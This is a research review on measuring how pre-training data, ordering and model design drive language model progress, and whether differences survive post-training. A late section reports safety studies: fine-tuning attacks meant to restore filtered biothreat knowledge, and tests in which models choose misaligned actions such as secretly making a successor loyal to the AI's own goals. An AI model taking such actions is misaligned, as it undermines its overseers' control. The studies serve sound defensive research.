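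Late branches can also underestimate a dataset's value. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) trained models on abstract, artificial data before, during or after ordinary language training, then fine-tuned them to answer questions. Models gained the most when the abstract data came first. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that early exposure can have a benefit that appears only after fine-tuning.

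The bias is reversed for memorization of particular texts. In the study by Banaei and colleagues, documents inserted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 steps kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of the run. A branch that ends soon after the model sees a fact will therefore overestimate how well the model would remember it after a long run.

The result also depends on what the model learned before the split. Ostapenko and colleagues started their branches from a model that had already seen a lot of medical text, so they measured what each source adds to that knowledge. The sources might rank differently if the branches started from another checkpoint. Testing several checkpoints from different runs would address this, but any run that doesn't already exist adds the full cost of training it.

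### Natural experiments inside a run

Sometimes ordinary training creates comparable groups without any intervention. For example, developers usually shuffle their data, so chance decides which texts a model sees early and which it sees late. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used this to measure memorization in the released checkpoints of Pythia, without training any models. They compared how the model's predictions changed on a batch of text after it trained on that batch with how they changed on held-out text over the same period:

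memorization = change on trained text − change on held-out text

This assumes that predictions on both sets would have improved equally if the model had trained on neither. The larger Pythia models memorized more and forgot more slowly, and the pattern was regular enough to predict memorization in larger models from smaller ones.

The tokenizer provides another natural experiment. A common method for building one starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. It stops when the vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose in advance, such as 32,000 tokens. The last tokens added and the first ones left out are about equally common, so which of them were included is close to arbitrary.

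Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, used this cutoff to find out how a token's presence in the vocabulary affects a model's ability to predict the corresponding text. If "hello" is in the vocabulary, the model predicts it as one token. Otherwise, it has to predict pieces such as "he" and "llo". Comparing all words inside the vocabulary with all words outside it would be misleading, because the words inside are more common. The study instead ranked the candidates in the order in which the tokenizer would add them and fitted

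average log-probability = f(rank) + ψW

to candidates within a window of 5,000 around the cutoff. Here f is a straight line, W is 1 for candidates in the vocabulary and 0 for the rest, and ψ is the jump at the cutoff. This method is called a regression discontinuity design. It assumes that the log-probability would change smoothly with rank if there were no cutoff, so that any sudden jump comes from being in the vocabulary.

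For a model with 57 million parameters, the estimated log-probability was −7.72 just inside the cutoff and −10.60 just outside it. The jump of 2.88 means the model gives the same text more than 17 times the probability when that text is a single token. For a model with 850 million parameters, the jump was about 1, or a factor of 2.7. The estimate was stable when the window included at least 1,000 candidates on each side of the cutoff.

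Lesci and colleagues still had to train new tokenizers and models, because developers rarely publish the candidates that their tokenizers left out. But they needed only one model for each estimate, not a second model with a different vocabulary. The estimate applies to tokens near the cutoff and doesn't show whether a larger vocabulary would improve the whole model. A larger vocabulary would also change the model's size and how the tokenizer splits the rest of the training text.

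Comparisons within a run also miss any benefit that the treated and untreated groups share. Banaei and colleagues could measure this benefit because they also had a control run. The log-probability per token of research papers they never inserted rose by 0.042, apparently because the inserted papers had made the model better at predicting research papers in general. Inserting a paper raised its own log-probability per token by only another 0.023, which is all that comparing inserted papers with others in the same run would have shown.

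The shared benefit usually matters more for explaining differences in capability, because developers add research papers to their data mainly to improve a model's performance on material it hasn't seen. Measuring that benefit takes a second run without the papers, although this run can branch from the first instead of starting from scratch.

### Can calculation replace retraining?

Data attribution tries to predict what would happen if developers removed some training examples and trained the model again. Most methods give each example i a weight wᵢ, which is 1 if the example is in the training data and 0 if it isn't. They then estimate how the final model's loss on a test question, f, would change if wᵢ fell slightly. This gives each example a score, and adding up the scores predicts the effect of removing a whole set R:

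change in loss ≈ −Σ ∂f/∂wᵢ, summed over the examples in R

The formula treats the effect of removal as a straight line. It should therefore work best when the set is small.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, showed how to calculate these derivatives exactly by working backward through every training step. To test the predictions, they removed random sets of examples, retrained the model with the same seed, and compared the predicted losses with the actual ones. When they fine-tuned a model with 2 billion parameters and removed 1% of the examples, the rank correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance. Accuracy declined as they removed more examples, up to 20%. The calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training the model and must be repeated for each test question.

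Pre-training is much harder to trace than fine-tuning because it takes many more steps. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to small models trained from scratch on a mixture of web text and artificial arithmetic. Over a full run of about 30,500 steps, the numbers in the calculation grew so large that 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting their growth fixed the overflow, but the predictions still had a correlation of only 0.17 to 0.22 with the results of actual retraining, which could easily be due to chance.

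The method worked well over short stretches of training. For a model with 152 million parameters, the correlation was 0.86 to 0.99 in four 100-step windows. For a smaller model, it fell to about zero when the window was 400 steps long, although the batch size changed as well. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) also identified the length of training and the learning rate as main sources of error in a related group of methods.

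Even accurate scores may apply only to one run. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the new ranking of individual blocks of text had almost no correlation with the old one (−0.01 to 0.09). The broader pattern was stable, with worked examples and simple arithmetic facts appearing two to three times as often as expected among both the 5% most helpful and the 5% most harmful blocks.

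The average score of the worked examples was close to zero because the helpful and harmful scores nearly canceled out. But when Lee and colleagues removed all the worked examples from a longer stretch of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of text at random. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so part of this effect may come from the format rather than the arithmetic. Either way, the average score would have been a poor guide to the value of the whole group.

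The share of extreme scores was a better guide. It ranked the four kinds of arithmetic data in the same order as the removals did, though four is too few to rely on. Researchers could use attribution to screen many kinds of data in one short branch, then train a few more branches to test the kinds with the most extreme scores.

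## How much past progress came from data, and how much from model design?

In small models, better data accounts for about two-thirds of the progress in public pre-training recipes between 2019 and 2025. Over a longer period and at larger scales, the switch from LSTMs to transformers probably mattered more than any other change. Both findings come from inexpensive experiments that retrained models using old recipes. The findings are compatible, but both imply slower progress than most regressions on released models do.

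### Seven years of recipes and datasets

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) built the grid of seven recipes and seven datasets that earlier sections used as an example. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one open recipe and one public corpus to represent what was publicly known. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, with changes that include new optimizers, position encodings, normalization layers and activation functions (the simple nonlinear functions inside each layer). The corpora start with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They end with UltraFineWeb, which draws on scrapes of the whole web and keeps the pages that a classifier scores as likely to improve a model's performance.

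Patel and Han trained combinations of these with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the compute multiplier was 12.0 for six years of better data and 3.7 for six years of better recipes. Patel and Han describe this as 3.24 times as much gain from data. Comparing logarithms is fairer because successive gains multiply. Better data was worth 3.6 doublings of compute and better recipes 1.9, so data accounted for 66% of the combined doublings.

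The grid's 49 runs used 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP each, or 1.5 × 10²⁰ in total. At 35% utilization, the cost formula gives about 124 GPU-hours and roughly $250. The actual cost was higher, because small models use GPUs inefficiently and the estimate leaves out hyperparameter sweeps, but a hobbyist could still have afforded the experiment.

The result fits other evidence. A year earlier, Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) reached the same conclusion from experience in the field, arguing that better data mattered far more than most recent technical changes, such as the Muon optimizer. Allen-Zhu reports that average scores differed by up to 7 points between datasets, which is more than the gain from Canon layers, a small architectural addition that mixes information between neighboring tokens. Allen-Zhu therefore trained all 64 models in the architecture comparison on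 one corpus. That corpus contains web text rewritten by a language model, which may explain its quality. In Allen-Zhu's earlier experiments, models often couldn't answer questions about a fact they had seen 100 times in identical words, but could after seeing it in varied wording.

### Do the two gains multiply?

Patel and Han find that an additive model explains 88% of the variance in scores, and conclude that the gains from data and recipes are mostly independent. As noted earlier, an additive model can fit this well even when the interaction is large. If the model gives each recipe and each dataset its own effect, it also has 12 free parameters for 49 scores and would explain about a quarter of the variance in pure noise.

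The compute figures suggest that the gains from data and model design overlap. Multiplying the 12.0× gain from data by the 3.7× gain from model design gives about 44×. But Patel and Han estimate the joint gain at 1.57× a year, which compounds to 15× over six years, slightly more than the gain from data alone.

Part of the gap could come from converting scores into compute, even if the scores add perfectly. Suppose the 2019 baseline gains 2 points from a tenfold increase in compute and 4 more from the next tenfold increase. Better data alone adds 2 points, which is worth 10× compute, and so does a better recipe alone. Together they add 4 points. The baseline needs 10× compute to gain the first 2 points and a further factor of about 3.2 to gain the next 2, so the joint multiplier is about 32, less than the 100 obtained by multiplying the two separate gains. Multiple-choice scores often follow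 such a curve in small models, which start near chance and improve slowly at first.

The gains may also actually overlap, for instance if cleaner text and a more stable optimizer both help with the same difficulty. The 12% of variance left over is consistent with such an overlap. The choice of years could also contribute, because the 44× depends only on the first and last years, while a yearly rate fitted to all seven would give less weight to an unusually weak corpus in 2019. The separate multipliers apply at 10¹⁹ FLOP, about three times the compute of a grid run, so if the joint rate comes from the grid, the comparison mixes two scales.

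Researchers could test this directly in a small follow-up by training three combinations at 10¹⁹ FLOP with five seeds each: the old recipe with new data, the new recipe with old data, and the new recipe with new data. They would also train the all-2019 baseline at four scales from 10¹⁹ to 4.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, with three seeds each, to find how much compute it needs to match each combination. This would cost about $3,000. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest baseline run would go through OpenWebText about four times, which is near the limit for repeating data without much harm to performance.

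### What small models leave out

Patel and Han acknowledge that they used tiny models, easy tests, limited tuning and one seed per cell of the grid, and that they did not investigate synthetic data. Some of these limits could bias the split between data and recipes. UltraFineWeb's developers selected text for its effect on model performance, so part of the 12.0× may reflect a close match between the text and the benchmarks. Limited tuning could change which dataset appears better, as it did in Wang and colleagues' experiments. It could also make the newer recipes look worse than they are, because developers designed them for much larger models.

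The effect of model size is harder to predict. Patel and Han think better data may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. Strict filters also force long runs to repeat their data. But newer corpora are also larger, an advantage the grid does not measure. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses 5.8 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText is large enough. A run of 10²³ FLOP would go through it 64 times. At that scale, having enough text could matter more than any filter.

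Patel and Han also argue that work on model design was important, mainly because it made larger training runs possible. As runs grow, gradients (the signals that tell the optimizer how to adjust each parameter) can explode or vanish, chips run out of memory, and training becomes too slow. Much research on architectures and software has gone into reducing these problems. FlashAttention, for example, makes a transformer run faster and use less memory, especially on long documents, without changing its predictions. Its compute multiplier is still 1 by definition, since it doesn't reduce the FLOP a model needs. A comparison at 10¹⁹ FLOP also doesn't measure the benefit of a change that keeps a run of 10²⁵ FLOP from failing.

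### Reverting old innovations

Gundlach and colleagues studied model design in more detail and covered a longer period, from 2012 to 2023. They started with a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one. The table shows how much compute each newer choice saved.

| Newer choice | Older choice | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
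| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Rotary position encoding | sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| Normalization before each block | normalization after each block | 1.87 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalization | layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning rate schedule | two earlier schedules | below 1.05 |
| AdamW optimizer | stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67–1.87 |

Most of these gains are small, and Gundlach and colleagues found that papers introducing a method tend to report larger gains than later comparisons do. The SGD result shows how much tuning matters. SGD performed very poorly with batches of more than 128 sequences, and the gap shrank to the size in the table only with smaller batches and settings from a recent paper. The combined gain was also much smaller than the product of the individual gains, as an earlier section described.

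At this scale, the full change from an LSTM to a modern transformer had a multiplier of 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues then multiplied this by estimates from other papers of 2× for mixtures of experts, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better tokenizers. This gives 76×, far below the 22,000× they take from observational work for the same years.

Their 3× for data is also much lower than the 12.0× of Patel and Han. The 3× comes from the DataComp-LM experiments, in which most older web corpora differed in efficiency by at most a factor of 3 at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. The DCLM corpus, which came out after 2023, reportedly improved on earlier data by a factor of 10. Much of the gap between the two estimates may therefore come from datasets released in 2024 and 2025, although they also differ in scale and benchmarks.

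### Gains that grow with compute

To explain the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the rest. The loss fell as C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and as C^(−0.089) for transformers with older components. By the formula given earlier for two scaling curves, the transformer's multiplier grows in proportion to

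C^(0.089/0.067 − 1) = C^0.33

or about 2.1-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. It is about 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and reaches roughly 1,300 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the paper's figure for frontier training compute in 2023.

The 1,300× gain assumes that developers choose the best model size, but developers who followed Kaplan's rule did not. Gundlach and colleagues therefore split the gain into factors of 352× for the architecture and 3.7× for correcting the rule. They calculated the 3.7× from Hoffmann's published scaling law instead of measuring it. The same calculation gives about 1.0×, or almost no gain, at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so Patel and Han could not have detected this improvement with their grid.

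The remaining changes, including mixtures of experts, contribute another 2.6×, for a total of about 3,360×. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the total and the corrected model size for 16%. The total depends heavily on the fitted exponents. If the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured, and the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP stays the same, the total ranges from 485× to 35,860×. The paper's first version gave 6,930×.

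Epoch AI objects that these experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, so the conclusion about frontier models requires extrapolating by about five orders of magnitude. Scaling trends can change over such a range. The LSTM may also have had a disadvantage, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published little about scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture, but they acknowledge that a more extensive search might narrow the gap. On the other hand, their models had a context length of only 128 tokens, which probably hides some of the transformer's advantage on long texts.

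The estimate for the remaining changes could be too low. Transformers with modern components had an exponent of 0.093, compared with 0.089 for older ones. Gundlach and colleagues treat this difference as negligible, but over a 10-million-fold increase in compute it would roughly double the benefit of the modern components. Mixtures of experts may also help more at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers in which the gain from them grew with compute. One found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP.

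Despite these uncertainties, other work also suggests that the most important changes needed scale. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a group at the University of Chicago reports, based on a literature review and small experiments, that the largest historical advances required a lot of compute to develop and validate.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because compute was growing. If compute had stayed fixed, they might have put more effort into methods that help small models, and small models might have improved faster than they did. The historical record can't show how much faster.

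### Why observational estimates are higher

The table compares the yearly compute multipliers from these experiments with the regression estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months.

| Source | Method | Period | Training compute | Multiplier per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | retraining, held-out loss | 2012–2023 | about 10¹⁵ FLOP | 1.2 |
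| Patel and Han | retraining, benchmark scores | 2019–2025 | up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | extrapolation from small runs | 2012–2023 | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | regression on published results | 2012–2023 | that of the published models | 2.8 |

Gundlach and colleagues say their estimate of 3,360× is only a factor of 6.5 below the observational total of 22,000×. But a gain of 2.8× a year compounds to about 93,000× over the eleven years they use for their own rate, which makes the gap about 28×. Fogelson, a coauthor, has written that the paper doesn't claim better data must fill the gap.

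Much of the difference between the rates in the table comes from scale. An experiment at fixed compute measures only what a better recipe adds at that scale. The models in a historical regression used more compute each year, so a single invention whose benefit grows with compute can look like a steady stream of new ones. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixtures of experts. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, while their efficiency relative to ordinary transformers stays at the assumed 2×. Using figures from the paper's first version, Forethought reports a total gain of 21,400× when compute grows as it did historically, but 155× when it stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

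Even for two recipes from successive years, the multiplier can depend on the amount of compute at which they are compared. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 methods would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, the multiplier is 3.3. If the company instead runs the 2026 methods at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that result, the multiplier is 2.5. The lower figure applies to a forecast in which compute stops growing. Davidson argues that the difference is small when companies compare recipes every few months, because compute grows little in between. The difference becomes very large when the older recipe dates from a decade earlier, as with LSTMs.

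The results also depend on the period studied. The regression by Ho and colleagues and the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues both include the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Patel and Han begin with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their period excludes the largest gain in the longer record. This difference is the main reason Patel and Han can attribute most progress to data, and Gundlach and colleagues can attribute most to architecture, without contradicting each other.

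By a rough calculation, scale could close much of the gap for 2019–2025. Six years of progress at 2.8× a year multiply to about 500×, which is 34 times the 15× in the grid. Correcting Kaplan's rule could account for 3.7× of that gap at the 2023 frontier, and mixtures of experts for another 2×, leaving a factor of 4.6. If mixtures of experts give 7× at that scale, the remaining factor is only 1.3. These gains may overlap, and the value of better data may change with scale, so the calculation only shows that the two rates could both be right.

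Observational estimates can also be too high for reasons unrelated to scale. Ho and colleagues assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. But the developers with the most compute may also have the best methods, and a regression can then attribute gains to the wrong cause. Epoch AI reports a critique by Parker Whitfill that this could have made the estimated rate of progress much too high. The comparison of released models by Mertens and colleagues showed two further problems with estimates from benchmark scores, which count as progress any gains from preparing for the test or from a teacher model's unrecorded compute. Neither of these two problems affects an experiment that retrains public recipes on public web text and counts all the training compute.

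But retraining public recipes also misses real progress, because companies don't publish their best methods and the grid leaves out post-training, synthetic data and most of the engineering behind large runs. Epoch AI guesses that total progress in training methods, including post-training, is around 10× a year, with an 80% credible interval of 2× to 50×. At 10× a year, six years would bring a millionfold gain, and Epoch AI admits that the known causes may not explain a gain that large.

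The split may also have changed since 2025. OpenAI has published the held-out loss of 13 of its pre-trained models, measured on code from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A curve of loss against release date doesn't show how much of the speedup came from larger runs, better data or better architectures. To find out, OpenAI would have to train models with its 2025 and 2026 recipes on each other's data at several scales.

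## Do differences made in pre-training survive post-training?

Differences between pre-trained models often survive post-training, but they can also shrink, grow or change direction. The public evidence comes from a few studies of models with at most 7 billion parameters, and most of these studies used much lighter post-training than leading developers do.

Most of the experiments so far scored base models, which have only been pre-trained. Users get models only after developers have fine-tuned them on example answers and often trained them further with reinforcement learning. These later stages can erase a gap between two models by teaching both the same skill, as in the earlier comparison of older and newer models after equal practice. A gap can also survive because fine-tuning leaves the underlying knowledge unchanged. Reinforcement learning can also widen a gap, because a base model that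 occasionally solves a problem can improve a lot, while one that never solves it has no successes to learn from.

These questions are hard to study with small models. If the models in both arms fail every test problem, before and after post-training, the study will show no difference, whatever effect the data or architecture had. Luo and colleagues cite *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) for a related warning that undertrained base models may be too weak to give stable results after post-training. Researchers can find a cheaper way to train a capable base model, or design tasks that a tiny model can learn.

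### Two data schedules, the same fine-tuning

Puro-2B, the 2-billion-parameter model trained on consumer graphics cards, takes the first approach. Luo and colleagues trained it in two phases. Phase 1 used 439 billion tokens and cost $1,840, at an estimated 31 cents per card-hour for hardware and electricity. Phase 2 continued training with more mathematics and code. The $4,400 version stopped after 480 billion tokens of Phase 2. It averaged 55.5% on 15 benchmarks, slightly above the 55.1% of Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B. The costs exclude failed runs and the experiments used to choose the data.

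To test whether a pre-training difference lasts, Luo and colleagues compared two versions of a model with a full Phase 2 of 960 billion tokens. Both started from the same Phase 1 checkpoint and drew on the same text. One version was trained on the text in random order while the learning rate fell almost to zero. The other was trained on sorted text, with the best-rated text last within each source that had quality ratings. The model would have learned little from that text at a learning rate near zero, so this version kept the rate constant for the last 29 billion tokens and then averaged the parameters of six late checkpoints. Each Phase 2 cost $5,050, and the pair cost $11,900 including the shared Phase 1.

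The sorted arm averaged 57.8% before fine-tuning and the shuffled arm averaged 56.0%. Sorting alone gave 57.2%, so about a third of the gap came from the other two changes. Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on three datasets, using three data orders for each. The table shows the sorted arm's lead in percentage points.

| Test | Lead before fine-tuning | Fine-tuning data | Lead after fine-tuning |
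|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +4.0 | mostly school mathematics | +1.8 |
| GSM8K | +4.0 | more mathematics, plus code | +2.0 |
| GSM8K | +4.0 | general mixture | −0.7 |
| Competition mathematics | +3.4 | general mixture | +3.8 |
| ARC Challenge | +4.1 | general mixture | +4.0 |
| HumanEval | +10.4 | general mixture | −1.6 |
| HellaSwag | −0.1 | general mixture | +7.3 |
| Average of 15 benchmarks | +1.8 | general mixture | +1.2 |

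About two-thirds of the average lead survived the general fine-tuning, but the change varied widely by benchmark. The lead on science questions hardly changed, the lead in programming disappeared, and a new lead appeared on HellaSwag. Across the 15 benchmarks, the correlation between the leads before and after fine-tuning is about −0.06, or 0.45 without HumanEval and HellaSwag. A developer who saw only the base models' scores could have guessed which arm would be better on average after fine-tuning, but not which tasks it would be better at. Some of the changes may come from the tests, since Luo and colleagues adapted the prompts and scoring to the fine-tuned models. HumanEval also has only 164 problems, so its 10-point lead amounts to 17 problems.

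The sorted arm scored 1.2 to 3.3 points higher in all six pairs of runs in the two settings that focused on mathematics. These repeats show that the result doesn't depend on the order of the fine-tuning data, but one arm may still have benefited from chance in Phase 2, which Luo and colleagues ran only once per arm.

Leaked test questions could also explain the sorted arm's lead. If the best-rated text contained some, the sorted arm saw them last and would retain them better. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it unlikely to explain a lead that persists through fine-tuning. Their argument is somewhat persuasive, especially for the longer mathematics and code setting, which also replayed some of the best-rated text to both arms. But even that setting used at most 1.4 billion tokens, a thousandth as many as pre-training, which may be too few to erase memorized answers. Searching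 the training text for the test questions would settle this more directly.

### When reinforcement learning needs a seed

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, instead designed the tasks to suit a tiny model. They trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated arithmetic word problems with worked solutions. By the cost formula, pre-training one model costs about $10.

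A program generates a network of quantities in which each depends on earlier ones, such as the number of animals in a zoo depending on the numbers of lions and elephants. It then writes the network as a story. The researchers can therefore vary a problem's difficulty, measured by the number of arithmetic operations, separately from its setting, such as a zoo or a school. They also know every correct intermediate step, and they count a solution as correct only if all the steps and the final answer are right.

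The two reported scores are pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt, and pass@128, the share that it solves at least once in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning that only makes a model more reliable raises pass@1. A rise in pass@128 suggests that the model can now solve problems it couldn't solve before.

In one experiment, the base model had trained on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Within 128 attempts, it could solve nearly all of these problems, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. Reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) for the familiar problems, but left its success rate within 128 attempts (pass@128) unchanged, whichever problems it practiced on. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42%. When the model practiced on problems with 7 to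 10 or 17 to 20 operations, its rewards soon stopped rising. Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier studies disagreed about whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities because they tested it at different levels of difficulty relative to the base model.

In a second experiment, which used the same reinforcement learning for every model, changing 1% of the pre-training text determined whether skills transferred from one setting to another. All the base models were pre-trained on problems of every difficulty in the first setting. In the second setting, they were pre-trained only on the simplest problems, with two operations, and the share of these in the text varied. Reinforcement learning then trained every model on both settings at every difficulty. Models whose pre-training text included none of the second setting, or only 0.1%, failed to transfer their skills to it. With 1%, they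 succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%.

The 1% threshold depends on what the rare text contains. When the rare text made up only 0.1% of the data but included problems of every difficulty, models did well in the rare setting after reinforcement learning, even if they had practiced only in the common setting. A developer can't use this experiment to determine how much chemistry or law a real corpus needs.

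Zhang and colleagues also varied mid-training, an intermediate stage in which the model still learns to predict the next token, but from a narrower selection of text. They gave each model the same total compute after pre-training and divided it differently between mid-training and reinforcement learning. Combining the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Using most of the compute for reinforcement learning helped on those problems, while mid-training helped more on problems just beyond the pre-training range. A study that fixed one division in advance could therefore have favored either stage, depending on which problems the researcher scored.

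These experiments isolate causes unusually well because the researchers wrote all the training text and know exactly what each model was trained on. But the setup is unrealistic. The models have a vocabulary of only 2,200 tokens and learn one kind of arithmetic, and their pre-training text already resembles the problems used in post-training. A model trained on web pages could pick up a missing skill from related text that researchers hadn't thought to count. The study is good evidence that small differences between base models can become large ones, but weak evidence about how often that happens in commercial models.

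### Safety studies with 7-billion-parameter models

Safety researchers have reason to ask what survives post-training, because anyone who downloads an open model can train it further. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the pre-training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models and compared them with a model trained on unfiltered data. They then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats to try to restore the missing knowledge.

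The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing post-training methods. Filtering did no measurable harm to unrelated abilities. The attack used less than a thousandth as many tokens as pre-training, so an attacker with more data might get further. The filtered models could also still use hazardous information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might.

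In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models pick up tendencies as well as facts from their training text. The web contains a lot of text about AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down, and a model might learn from it how an AI is supposed to behave. The researchers compared four models, again with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. The first used ordinary data and reused the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*, so its pre-training added no cost. The second left out most text about AI. The third added machine-written documents, about 1% of the data, in which AI systems behave badly in high-stakes situations, and the fourth added a similar share in which they behave well.

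Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. They fine-tuned each on 2.15 million conversations and trained it on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The test consists of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor model loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

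| Pre-training data | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 35% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 31% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 27% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 13% |

The arm with good examples kept most of its advantage over the ordinary arm, though the gap fell from 36 points to 22. The benefit of removing text about AI shrank from 14 points to 4. The arm with bad examples started out worst but finished better than the ordinary arm. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear idea of bad behavior may be easier to train out of it, but they don't claim to have explained the result. The rate for the arm with bad examples had already dropped sharply early in mid-training, although the share of bad examples stayed the same.

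Bad examples left lasting harm when they were added late in training, but not when they were spread through the whole of it. When the researchers added them only during mid-training or in a short extra stage after it, the models chose the misaligned action in 67% and 73% of cases respectively before post-training, and in about 45% after it. Good examples worked about as well late as throughout, with a misaligned rate after post-training of 15% when they were added in a final 1 billion tokens and 13% when they were added throughout. This final stage takes about 36 GPU-hours beyond the ordinary model, or roughly $70 at $2 an hour, compared with $40,000 for a full run.

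The good examples also lowered the base model's rate from 40% to 6% on a separate set of scenarios for which the researchers had written no documents, so the effect isn't limited to memorized answers. It may still depend on how closely the documents resemble the test, since fictional stories about kind and loyal AI companions helped much less.

The result has other limits. Tice and colleagues trained only one model per arm, and their error bars cover only differences in the wording and order of the test questions. A 4-point difference could easily be due to chance, while a 22-point difference probably isn't. The arm with good examples also scored about 4 points lower on average across seven ability benchmarks and 11 points lower on ARC Easy, so the arms differ in more than their attitudes. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting badly when given a real task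 and real tools.

Pre-training on good examples doesn't seem to be the only way to get a low rate of misaligned actions. Without such pre-training, the finished 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chose the misaligned action in 15% of cases, nearly matching the best arms. It differs from those arms in many ways, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause, but stronger training of other kinds might have closed much of the gap between the arms.

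### What a crossed design costs

A researcher can test whether a pre-training difference depends on the post-training that follows by applying each post-training method to each base model. The smallest such study has two pre-training arms and two post-training arms, giving four finished models. It needs only two pre-training runs, because each base model can be copied and post-trained in both ways. This saves compute in the same way as branching from a shared checkpoint, with the split at the very end of pre-training.

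If one pre-training run costs P and one post-training run costs Q, the bills are

one post-training recipe: 2P + 2Q

two recipes, reusing each base model: 2P + 4Q

two recipes, every model from scratch: 4P + 4Q

At the scale of Tice and colleagues' study, P is about $40,000. Their fine-tuning on conversations used about 4 billion tokens, or 0.7% of the number used in pre-training, and would cost about $300. Including the answer pairs, Q might be $500. The three designs then cost $81,000, $82,000 and $162,000, so the second post-training recipe adds about 1% to the cost. All 18 of Luo and colleagues' fine-tuning runs together used about 11 billion tokens, which would cost roughly $60 at the price per token of Phase 2.

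Reinforcement learning can be much more expensive, because the model has to write many attempts for each problem. Zhang and colleagues estimate its cost in equivalent training tokens as

T = (5/3) × problems × attempts per problem × tokens per attempt

With 200,000 problems, 6 attempts each and 2,048 tokens per attempt, one pass through the problems takes as much compute as training on 4.1 billion tokens, or 41% of pre-training. Adding a second such post-training recipe would raise the study's total compute by 29%. If post-training took as much compute as pre-training, the second recipe would raise the total by 50%, from 4P to 6P, where P is the compute for one pre-training run. Even then, reusing the base models would take a quarter less compute than training all four models from scratch.

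Cheap post-training runs can't replace repeated pre-training runs. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 1 point between base models trained with different seeds, and 0.4 points between post-training runs on the same base model. With three base models per arm, each post-trained once, the difference between the arms has a standard error of 0.88 points. Post-training each base model three times lowers this only to 0.84, because most of the noise comes from pre-training.

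The change in the gap between two post-training recipes is easier to measure. Chance variation in a base model carries over to both of its post-trained versions, so subtracting one score from the other removes it. In the same example, the standard error of the change is 0.46 points. The interaction is therefore easier to detect than the main effect, though the reverse is usually true. This requires the chance variation to carry over equally, which may not happen if one recipe teaches the tested skill so thoroughly that the starting point no longer matters.

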